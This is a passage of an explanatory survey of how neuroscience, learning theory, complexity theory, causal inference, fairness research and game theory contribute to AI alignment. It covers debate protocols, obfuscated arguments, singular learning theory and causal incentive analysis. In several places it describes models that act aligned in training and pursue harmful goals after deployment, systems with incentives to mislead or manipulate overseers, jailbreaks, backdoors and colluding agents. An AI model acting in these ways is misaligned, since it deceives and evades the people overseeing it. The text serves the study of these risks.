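| Biophysical models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and recorded activity | Simulating a mind |
| Cognitive architectures | Scale up probabilistic models of human reasoning | Simulation and oversight |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Make a model's representations more like a person's | Specifying behaviour, robustness |
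| Evolutionary curriculum | Train AI through stages modelled on evolution | Specifying behaviour |
| The brain's loss functions | Infer the objectives that drive learning in the brain | Specifying behaviour |

The last proposal would partly use inverse reinforcement learning, and so inherits the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

Mineault and colleagues accept that a faithful copy of the brain would reproduce human bias and violence, so they recommend copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. That requires knowing which properties of the brain produce safe behaviour, which they say is very hard to forecast. Simulating the brain in detail would avoid this choice, but they expect it to take many years. Many of the proposals in their roadmap had appeared only in white papers, blog posts and short talks, so it is better evidence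 of interest than of results.

### A small field's share

Jack Lindsey co-wrote a 2019 model of how the retina and visual cortex represent images and later supervised the workspace study at Anthropic. Adam Shai studied neurons in the mouse visual cortex before co-founding Simplex, a research organisation that studies the geometry of neural networks' internal representations.

A small field can send a large share of its people into alignment and still supply few of the researchers there, so a few visible careers might reflect unusual enthusiasm within the field. A field of 2,000 people, for example, would have to send 6% of them into alignment to supply a fifth of a workforce of 600.

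It is unclear whether computational neuroscience has such a high rate. Sharkey is surprised that so few neuroscientists have started studying large artificial networks, given how similar the methods are. But the field's rate could be lower than he expected and still be higher than computer vision's. Gates's interviews included too few people from the field to settle the question.

AI companies' resources may draw some neuroscientists away from universities, since *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) notes that academic groups can't match the companies' computing power, data or engineering staff. Others can contribute without moving. The 2024 roadmap has 15 authors, none of whom listed a major AI company as an affiliation. A census based on employers would probably miss all of them, including any who now work mainly on safety.

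## What does learning theory supply?

Learning theorists study when a program that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem needs, and whether someone with a slow computer can check the answers of someone with a fast one. Alignment researchers need both fields, because they want to know how a model will behave on inputs nobody tested and how people can judge work they couldn't do themselves. They drew on complexity theory for the original argument for debate as an alignment method, and on learning theory for an account of which solution training is likely to reach.

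### Why generalisation is an alignment problem

Suppose a program has to learn a yes-or-no rule about ten on-off switches, which have 1,024 possible settings. If the training data cover 1,000 of them, the answer for each of the other 24 could be yes or no, so $2^{24}$ different rules, almost 17 million, fit the data perfectly and differ only on the settings the data omit. A language model's training covers a far smaller fraction of its possible inputs.

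Learning theorists usually get round this with two assumptions. The learner chooses from a limited set of rules, and new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. If there are $N$ rules and the learner finds one that gets $n$ randomly drawn examples right, then with 95% confidence its error rate is at most about

$$\frac{\ln N + 3}{n}$$

If a program picks one of a million rules because it fits 10,000 random examples perfectly, learning theory guarantees with 95% confidence that the rule will be wrong on at most 0.17% of new examples from the same source. The guarantee no longer holds when the inputs change. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, DeepMind and UK AISI, gave an example to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things,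 and then trained it to write poetry. Its factual answers stayed inoffensive, but it readily wrote racist poems.

A model's inductive biases determine which rule it learns when several fit the training data. According to UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems for theorists, these biases come from choices such as the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the training data and the way developers split text into tokens. Goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun, happens when the biases favour the wrong rule. In the worst case on UK AISI's list, a model behaves in training exactly as an aligned one would, then pursues harmful goals after deployment. More tests like those in training couldn't distinguish the two models, so the outcome would depend on which one the training process favours.

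Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. Irving recalls that in 2018 or 2019 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected its behaviour to shift somewhere beyond human ability, where there is no training data. Later results partly support both views. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also began to praise dictators. OpenAI researchers found that the effects of training on good behaviour spread too. Irving says this kind of spread is very poorly understood.

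### What UK AISI asks theorists

UK AISI organises its list around the points at which learning can go wrong. The table gives one question from each part.

| Area | Example question |
|---|---|
| Training dynamics | Which measurements would show that a training run is heading for one kind of solution and not another? |
| Inductive bias | Which optimisers and architectures favour helpful behaviour over deceptive behaviour? |
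| Scalable oversight | Can theorists tell whether training has converged, since guarantees about debate hold only if it has? |
| Worst-case robustness | After someone finds a jailbreak, how much new data would provably rule it out without retraining from scratch? |
| Training data | What is the least data a developer could remove to suppress a harmful ability? |
| Reward hacking | When can a system learn what people value if it never observes it directly? |
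| Continual learning | How quickly does a model lose its safety training as it goes on learning? |
| Agent foundations | What should an agent believe and do when it is part of the world it reasons about? |

UK AISI knows of no earlier work on the jailbreak question or on a provable limit to how fast models forget safety training. Other questions are about ordinary engineering, such as why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others. UK AISI wants theorists either to explain these practices or to show that it is safe to ignore them. Much of this work would require experiments on trained models as well as proofs, so learning theorists who took it up might need new skills.

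### Debate as a result in complexity theory

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only the questions in the class P. If an AI system proposes answers for the judge to check, together they can handle the questions in NP, such as large sudokus, whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check.

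Debate adds an opponent. Alice makes a statement $x$ in support of her answer to the question $q$, Bob makes a reply $y$, and the judge $H$ decides. Alice can be sure of winning if

$$\exists x\ \forall y\quad H(q,x,y)=1$$

In words, there is some statement that convinces the judge no matter what Bob replies. Each further round adds another statement and reply to the formula. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One such problem is deciding who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

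Irving and colleagues explain the idea with prime numbers. There are 82,025 primes up to $2^{20}$, or a little over a million. Suppose Alice says there are 82,026, and the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Bob asks Alice how many primes are in each half of the range. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, and hers must add up to 82,026, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and they split that half the same way. After 20 splits, Alice is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can test. Doubling the range adds only one more split.

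The judge may not have to read much of the transcript either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any question a debate can settle, the number of places in the transcript the judge must check grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Irving and colleagues described their complexity results only as analogies. They didn't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. Their approach depends on their claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

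### Obfuscated arguments

That claim failed in experiments at OpenAI. Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the background. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the team found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules, then got stuck on one. A debater could give a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. If the dishonest debater asked where the mistake was, the honest one could say only that there must be one somewhere.

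Prime numbers again give a simple example. A fast test can show that the product of two very large primes isn't prime without finding its factors. Nobody knows a fast way to find the factors with ordinary computers, and RSA encryption depends on this. Alice falsely claims that the product is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows she is lying but has to guess which range to challenge, and a correct guess only leaves him with ten smaller ranges to choose from.

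The 2018 theory avoids the problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power, so that Bob can find the factor. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues looked for a protocol that works when Bob can't find it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One earlier solution was to have the debaters write out the full argument in advance. For a large program, that would mean documenting every part of the code so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any criticism.

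In their alternative, Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right and loses if she is wrong. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

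Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob's error is only 0.1, and if she repeats the trick on that subclaim, his next error is about 0.01. Hiding a mistake therefore gains her very little. An honest Alice can still win against a lying Bob, because the stakes rise each round and a person judges the last round.

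Bob could also defeat a true argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to all its subclaims. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, for some modest $\rho$.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives $\rho = 4$. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has $\rho = 100$, because a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to certainty that one of them is wrong. If Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true.

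Bob also needs much more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes $q\,2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round. With ten subclaims this is about 10.7 billion, ignoring constants. An argument with ten subclaims at each of five levels has only 100,000 smallest pieces, so writing it all out would take less computation than the theorem's bound. The theorem therefore offers an advantage only for arguments that are both enormous and very stable. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes among its open problems whether an exponential overhead is unavoidable.

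An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers at UC Berkeley and UT Austin found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors. The new version, from July 2026, limits the doubt about each subclaim on its own, whereas the earlier one used conditional probabilities. Irving had said in June that the field still had no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

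Even a flawless protocol would depend on its human judges. UK AISI asks theorists how the estimator could stop a debater from exploiting people's systematic mistakes, such as the confident errors in the sandwiching experiments. It also asks how to tell when several pieces of evidence that look independent come from the same source, because the debate could otherwise produce more confidence than the evidence justifies.

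### Singular learning theory

The prover-estimator theorems describe the result of debate training if it reaches an equilibrium, where neither debater could do noticeably better by changing strategy, but they don't show that training will reach one. Where training ends up is a question for learning theory, and one ambitious attempt to answer it uses singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe set out in 2009.

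Statisticians often penalise a model for each parameter, typically by half the logarithm of the number of examples. This penalty is misleading for a neural network, because many different parameter settings compute the same function. Watanabe replaced half the parameter count with the learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which measures how fast the set of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the allowed loss falls.

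In a model with two parameters and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings with a loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$. The area is proportional to $\varepsilon^1$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the second parameter has no effect and the loss is $w_1^2$, the settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The width is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The second model is simpler even though both have two parameters.

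Watanabe's theory applies to Bayesian learning, which gives every parameter setting a weight according to how well it explains the data. The learner's probability for the region around a solution is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is the free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the average loss per example, and the logarithm is natural. Learning favors the solution with the lowest free energy.

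Suppose a crude solution has a loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one, but a $\lambda$ that is 5 lower. With $n$ examples, the higher loss reduces the log odds of the crude solution by $0.01n$, and the lower $\lambda$ increases them by $5\log n$. The two effects cancel near $n = 4{,}200$. With 1,000 examples, the reduction is 10 and the increase is about 34.5, so the odds favor the crude solution by about 45 billion to one. With 10,000 examples, the reduction is 100 and the increase is only 46, so the odds favor the accurate solution by an even larger factor. The odds go from 100 to 1 for the crude solution to 100 to 1 against it between about 3,650 and 4,700 examples.

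The formula leaves out smaller terms, and *Programs as Singularities* (2025) warns that these can affect the competition. In this example, a constant advantage of 5 for the crude solution would delay the crossover to about 4,730.

The most important case for alignment may be when two solutions have the same loss, because their training scores can't distinguish them. *Patterning* (2026) explains that the learner then favours the one with the lower $\lambda$. This would be reassuring if honest behaviour always had the lower $\lambda$, but the theory doesn't guarantee that.

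Competition between solutions might also explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and learns the general rule much later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats this as a switch between solutions with different learning coefficients ($\lambda$). After $n$ training examples, a Bayesian learner's expected error on new examples is roughly $\lambda/n$, so if two solutions both fit the training data perfectly, the one with the lower $\lambda$ should generalise better.

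### Evidence from trained models

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) confirmed in very small models that the preferred solution changes at a critical number of examples, as the theory predicts.

Nobody can compute $\lambda$ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it around the trained parameters, $w^*$. They make many small random changes, with a pull back towards $w^*$, and measure how much the loss rises. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimate as

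$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right)$$

where the average is over the random changes and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss restrains them. If the loss barely rises, many nearby settings are almost as good, and the estimate is low. The result depends on $\beta$, on the number of examples and on the strength of the pull.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reviews progress on such estimates. In small transformers, changes in the estimate marked stages of learning. In models whose mechanisms researchers already knew, a refined version distinguished the roles of different attention heads. Researchers have since applied these methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. But at that size they had no independently known mechanism against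 which to check the results. They also hadn't separated the estimate from Fisher information, an older measure of how much each parameter matters.

Rigorous results so far cover much smaller networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds on $\lambda$ for networks with three layers.

The larger gap is that developers train models by gradient descent, not Bayesian learning. Gradient descent follows a single path towards lower loss and may stop at a solution that a Bayesian learner would reject. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, calls it "a central open question" whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent finds. The worked example above is a precise result about an idealised learner, so applying it to real models is still only a hypothesis.

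The theory of debate has been tested less. Experiments have measured whether debate makes human and AI judges more accurate, but not whether the theorems' conditions hold. Irving says today's models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of argument, so experiments with them can't show how a debate with hundreds of steps between much stronger systems would go.

### Is theory too slow to help?

Critics can point out that AI companies have made great progress without a theory of why their methods work, while theorists are still struggling with three-layer networks. Some theorists concede much of this. Members of UK AISI's alignment team founded the non-profit Resolution in 2026 with Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Resolution's founders say that no theory non-profit has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. Irving, Resolution's chief scientist,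 thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years.

The founders mainly reply that AI systems can speed up the work. A computer can check a proof, so mathematics gives an AI system a clearer signal of success than most research does. The error in the prover-estimator theorem partly supports them. A program that checks formal proofs would probably have rejected the original argument, but someone would still have had to find a better definition of stability. Resolution's founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that machines don't yet have the judgement of the best researchers. They aren't confident that automation will work in time.

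Irving also argues that the mathematics may not need to be deep. He thinks researchers haven't tried very hard to find the right definitions, and that a good model of how AI systems combine quick guesses with step-by-step reasoning might take only six months or a year to develop. If he is right, this lack of effort would explain why so little theory exists, and theory could still succeed.

A theorist can also help by showing that a method will fail, so that developers don't rely on it. Barnes found the best-known obstacle to debate, obfuscated arguments, by experiment, and theorists modelled it afterwards, so it supports this point less than it seems to.

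The most persuasive argument for theory is that nobody can run experiments on an AI system far more capable than any that exists, but a mathematical model can at least describe one crudely. This justifies some investment in theory but doesn't show that the work will succeed. Resolution aims to prove guarantees only for training methods under stated assumptions, not for neural networks, and UK AISI expects such guarantees to be one part of the argument that a system is safe. A theorist could therefore help a developer choose between two oversight methods long before anyone has a complete theory of deep learning.

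### Careers

Daniel Murfet left a tenured position in pure mathematics to lead research at Timaeus, and then helped found Resolution. Simon Marshall wrote his doctorate at Leiden on quantum computing, including quantum complexity theory, and now works mainly on debate in UK AISI's alignment team. Paul Christiano was already sketching alignment methods based on language models at OpenAI in 2017. He has since studied when a developer can defend a model against a backdoor, which UK AISI connects to the question of what is efficiently learnable.

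Irving, the lead author of the original debate paper, has a doctorate in computational physics and once worked on simulations at Pixar. He would not be counted under learning theory or complexity theory in a census by field of doctorate.

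## What do causal inference and fairness research supply?

Causal inference researchers study what would happen if someone changed something, and fairness researchers study whether a model treats some groups worse than others. The two subfields share tools, since some definitions of fairness are causal. Alignment researchers have readily adopted causal methods to predict what an AI system would try to influence and to test interpretability claims. Fairness research offers a theorem about conflicting aims and long experience with audits, but there is little sign that many fairness researchers have moved into alignment.

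### Interventions and causal graphs

Suppose people who see polarising posts on a social network click more than other people. The posts may cause the clicking, or angry people may seek out such posts and click more on everything. To find out, an experimenter can intervene by choosing the posts at random, so that a user's mood no longer affects which ones appear. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, writes $do(X=x)$ for an intervention that sets the variable $X$ to the value $x$.

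A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A structural causal model adds a function for each variable that computes the variable's value from the variables that point to it and from random factors outside the model. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. If the model is right, a researcher can use it to predict the effect of a change that nobody has made.

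### Incentives to control a variable

Analysts had long used graphs called influence diagrams to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used them to predict the behaviour of a system trained to pursue an objective. The paper's causal influence diagrams mark one variable as the system's decision and at least one other as its utility, the quantity the system tries to maximise.

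One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing users' opinions. The designers want the recommender to match users' interests without changing their opinions to get more clicks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calm post gets 10 clicks per 100 views and leaves opinions alone. A polarising post would get only 8 from the same users, but it makes them more emotional, and they click 14 times. A recommender that maximises clicks will choose the polarising post. If it showed that post to users who somehow kept the opinions they would have had after the calm one, clicks would fall from 14 to 8. The recommender therefore gains from its effect on opinions, and Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. In general, a system has such an incentive over a variable $X$ if, for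 every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Here $U$ is the utility, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under another decision $d$ while everything else followed the policy.

A designer can often find the risk without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows this incentive over $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path

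$$\text{decision} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow X \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow \text{utility}$$

The incentive can arise only if such a path exists. When one does, some numbers would produce the incentive, though the real ones may not.

The rule also suggests fixing the problem by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions. Influenced opinions then have no arrow to the utility, and with the numbers above the recommender chooses the calm post because its reward is higher, 10 to 8. The prediction has to leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user, for example by estimating the clicks each post would get if it were the only one on offer.

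The redesigned recommender can still change users' opinions as a side effect, even without an incentive to do so. If the original users had preferred the polarising post, it would have shown that post and changed their opinions. Everitt and colleagues say their definition doesn't cover side effects. Their rule also can't compare the strengths of two incentives, and it requires the designer to know which variables affect which. That is easier to know when it follows from the design of the system, as with a reward formula, than when it depends on human psychology.

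The same reasoning applies to an AI system that earns reward from a person's approval. A path runs from its actions through the person's beliefs to the reward, so the system may have an incentive to mislead them. Everitt and colleagues connect this to Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced system would manipulate its objective or its overseer. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies the path rule to "delicate" parts of the world, which an agent should have no reason to influence.

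Everitt and colleagues also applied their diagrams to fairness. In their example, a university wants to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education. Once the predictor has the school as an input, race adds no useful information. But the prediction would often have been different if the applicant's race had been different, because the school would have been different. This makes the predictor unfair under counterfactual fairness, a causal definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Everitt and colleagues proved that in such a case every optimal predictor is unfair in this sense, so deleting race from the data doesn't help. Hiding the school does help, but it makes the predictions less accurate.

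In safety work the same property can be desirable, because designers want a system's decisions to respond to its shutdown button.

### Causal tests of interpretability claims

A neural network is a causal system, and researchers can intervene on any part of it. They can therefore test a claim about how a network works in much the same way as a claim about a drug.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks one group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The researcher then runs it on 4, 5 and 6 and copies that group's activity from this run into the first. If the claim is right, the network should now add 9 and 3 and output 12. Atticus Geiger and his collaborators at Stanford call this an interchange intervention, and score a claim by how often such swaps produce the predicted output.

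The researcher's description of the network, in this case "add the first two, then add the third", is a small causal model. It is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Geiger's group built on a theory that Beckers and Halpern had proposed in 2019, and early work applied the analysis to natural language inference, the task behind the SNLI dataset. The idea reached interpretability partly through NLP, so its use there isn't evidence that causal inference researchers changed fields.

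Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a similar test in 2022, largely independently. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues complained that little work had been done to measure how well an interpretation explains a model's behaviour. Their method, causal scrubbing, starts from the idea that a claim about a network implies that some of the network's activity can change without affecting its behaviour. In the addition example, the researcher would replace the group's activity with activity from an input whose first two numbers have the same sum, such as 2, 1 and 9. The answer should still be 6. Activity that the researcher considers irrelevant can come from any input. Redwood used the method to study induction in a small language model and a network that checks whether brackets balance.

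The two tests can give different results. Geiger's group makes swaps that should change the answer in a predicted way, while causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave it unchanged. Causal scrubbing also compares average results over many inputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Both methods check only the final output, so a description with an invented step that never affects the output could still pass. Neither method generates the claim it tests, and Stanford AI Lab warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the real causal structure.

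This looks like another case of the duplicated work that Stephen Casper complained about in interpretability, as a commenter on his critique suspected. Geiger (2025) later described causal scrubbing, activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering in one mathematical language based on causal abstraction. That supports the complaint, since a common theory would have been useful earlier. But the second attempt wasn't simply wasted, because it produced a different test.

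### Why two kinds of fairness can conflict

The best-known theorem in fairness research concerns predictors that flag people, such as a score that courts use to estimate who will reoffend. Three measures of error matter:

- precision, the fraction of flagged people who do reoffend
- the miss rate, the fraction of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag
- the false positive rate, the fraction of non-reoffenders whom it flags wrongly.

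The base rate $p$ is the fraction of a group who reoffend. Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out in 2017 that these four numbers are tied together:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times(1-\text{miss rate})$$

Suppose a score that predicts reoffending has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 2,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 1,000 people reoffend and the score flags 700 of them. At a precision of 0.8 it flags 875 people in total, so it wrongly flags 175 of the 1,000 people who don't reoffend, or 17.5%. In the second group the base rate is 0.2, so 400 people reoffend and the score flags 280 of them. It flags 350 people in total, so it wrongly flags 70 of the 1,600 who don't reoffend, or about 4.4%. People who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group,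 although the score's precision and miss rate are the same in both.

Equalising the false positive rates would worsen either the miss rate or the precision for one group. Lowering the first group's rate to 4.4% at the same precision would mean missing 82.5% of its reoffenders. Raising the second group's to 17.5% with the same miss rate would reduce its precision to 0.5. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the score produces no false positives, and neither is likely in practice.

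More data can't resolve this kind of conflict, so somebody has to decide which errors matter most and who should bear them. The equation holds for any yes-or-no detector, including one that monitors an AI agent. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with the same precision and miss rate would falsely flag fewer than two in every 10,000 harmless actions. A developer who promises that precision for such a rare event is therefore promising an extremely low false alarm rate.

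Most conflicts between alignment aims are less absolute. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* cites a 2021 finding that methods for reducing toxic speech from language models can bias the models against marginalised groups, a problem that a better method might avoid. The paper also cites a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that learning which is both robust and private is harder than learning with either property alone, and better engineering cannot completely remove that difficulty. Fairness researchers' experience is useful here because they have had to distinguish trade-offs that a better model could reduce from those that follow from the definitions.

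### Audits and what the labels measure

Fairness researchers developed ways to audit systems that companies already sell. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender, and reported accuracy separately for combinations of gender and skin type. An overall score could have hidden poor accuracy on a smaller group. Ethics researchers developed datasheets and model cards, standard documents that describe a dataset or a model. Safety researchers use comparable documents, such as safety cases, which set out the argument that a system is safe.

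An audit is only as reliable as its labels. A court risk score may be meant to predict crime, but the data usually record arrests. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, that group's measured base rate is too high, which introduces an error into the calculation above. A reward model has the same weakness, because its labels record which answer people preferred, and they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one.

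*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found concerns about measurement validity in both AI ethics and AI safety research. Ethics researchers have argued that a benchmark can measure what a model does but not how it affects people's perception and behaviour. Among safety researchers, Levinstein and Herrmann have argued that probes meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence may detect only properties such as negation. NLP researchers have similar doubts about benchmark validity.

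### How separate are safety and ethics?

Researchers have measured the divide in three ways: who writes papers together, what the papers discuss, and what researchers report about their own work.

In Roytburg and Miller's data, 83.1% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. If researchers with purely safety or purely ethics papers chose collaborators at random from both groups, the figure would be about 50%. The rate is 73.5% for safety alone and 68.2% for ethics alone. Both are lower than the overall rate because each counts all the collaborations between the fields but only one field's internal collaborations.

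Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging links between safety and ethics. Their detailed results instead report that the 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this network regardless of field, so the statistic is weak evidence of a divide.

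Safety and ethics researchers are also less closely connected in the co-authorship network than chance would predict. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5% if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected that closely, so part of the apparent gap comes from ethics researchers being more scattered. The 83.1% is better evidence because it measures direct collaboration.

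*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* used a language model to classify the content of about 3,500 AI safety and AI ethics papers. It classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to join them, and 32 attacked the other side's framing. 60% of safety papers never referred to ethics, compared with 75% of ethics papers that never referred to safety. About 1.5% of ethics papers were confrontational, over four times the rate for safety papers.

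Some of these papers cover topics that give no reason to engage. A study of a circuit in a small transformer would count as disengaged even if its writer admired fairness research. The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers, their judgements at first agreed only weakly to moderately with the model's scores, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38. The kappas rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's explanations and revised some of their own judgements, so the later figures are less independent.

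Among the 163 papers, 15 of the 59 bridging papers and 12 of the 32 confrontational ones dealt with reward modelling, around three times the rate among disengaged papers. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers dealt with adversarial robustness, compared with a fifth of disengaged papers. The two fields overlap mostly on the question of whose values a model should follow. A fairness researcher who wanted to enter alignment could probably do so most directly through reward modelling or evaluation.

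*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them about research with human subjects. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines the least, and significantly less than social or governance researchers. They also saw less advantage in human studies over methods such as automated benchmarks. Yet researchers in every discipline wanted to use human studies more than they did.

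Most of the participants came through a conference founded to bring safety and ethics together, and 77 of the 93 identified with more than one area, so the sample probably understates the divide between the two. The study also groups people by method, so its technical researchers may include some who work on fairness.

### The arguments on each side

Many ethics researchers think that work on future catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI systems are already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Some ethics researchers also argue that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. That objection has weakened since 2022, when researchers made it, because the systems are now far more capable. The distraction argument doesn't depend on capability, but it assumes that the fields compete for the same money. Roytburg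 and Miller don't measure whether they do, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* leaves funding as an open question.

Ethics researchers also object to aligning models to a single objective. If people disagree about values, that objective may reflect the preferences of whoever defined it. Reward modelling researchers face this problem whenever they average the judgements of annotators who want different things.

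Some safety researchers think ethics research is hard to act on, because calls for justice or inclusion don't specify a change to a model's design or training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It applies poorly to fairness metrics, which are precise enough to prove theorems about. It is stronger when a developer has to choose between metrics, since a proof that two definitions of fairness conflict doesn't settle which to prefer.

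Practical obstacles also separate people who agree. Bo and colleagues' respondents ranked lack of time as the greatest barrier to human studies, followed by lack of funding. One had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks described fitting social questions into a thesis that had to look like ordinary AI research. A junior researcher with such an adviser might never get to choose between the two fields. Another technical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss human studies as "woman" research.

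One interviewee thought that safety groups dominated even the joint conference because they "have money and presence". If so, money could draw fairness researchers into alignment, but it could also encourage them to relabel their existing work as alignment.

### Careers

Few documented careers cross the divide. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, lists affiliations with Carnegie Mellon University's philosophy department and Google DeepMind, but these alone don't show a move from one field to the other.

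Some natural language processing (NLP) researchers have worked on both fairness and alignment. Alicia Parrish led the work on the bias benchmark BBQ and the two-turn debate experiments, and Samuel Bowman worked on both. A census would probably class them under NLP, so it would not count their work on bias as a contribution from fairness research.

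## What do multi-agent systems and game theory supply?

Most alignment research concerns one AI system and the people it works for. Game theorists and multi-agent researchers study several decision-makers whose choices affect one another. Their work matters for alignment when different people's AI agents interact, or when a developer uses one AI system to check another. So far they have supplied mainly problems and proofs, though in 2026 some prominent economists began working on alignment themselves.

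### Cooperative AI and its failures

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The field would study how to understand other agents, communicate with them, make commitments they will believe, and build institutions such as norms and legal systems. For example, a driver in heavy traffic may let another car cross several lanes only if it commits to keep moving and not stay in the driver's lane.

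Dafoe and colleagues estimated that 10% to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning papers went to work on games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss, compared with 2% in economics papers. They sorted papers by keywords, so the figures are rough. Pure conflict is rare even among simple games. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two choices and rank the outcomes, the great majority include some common interest.

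*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Conflict happens when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually at someone else's expense.

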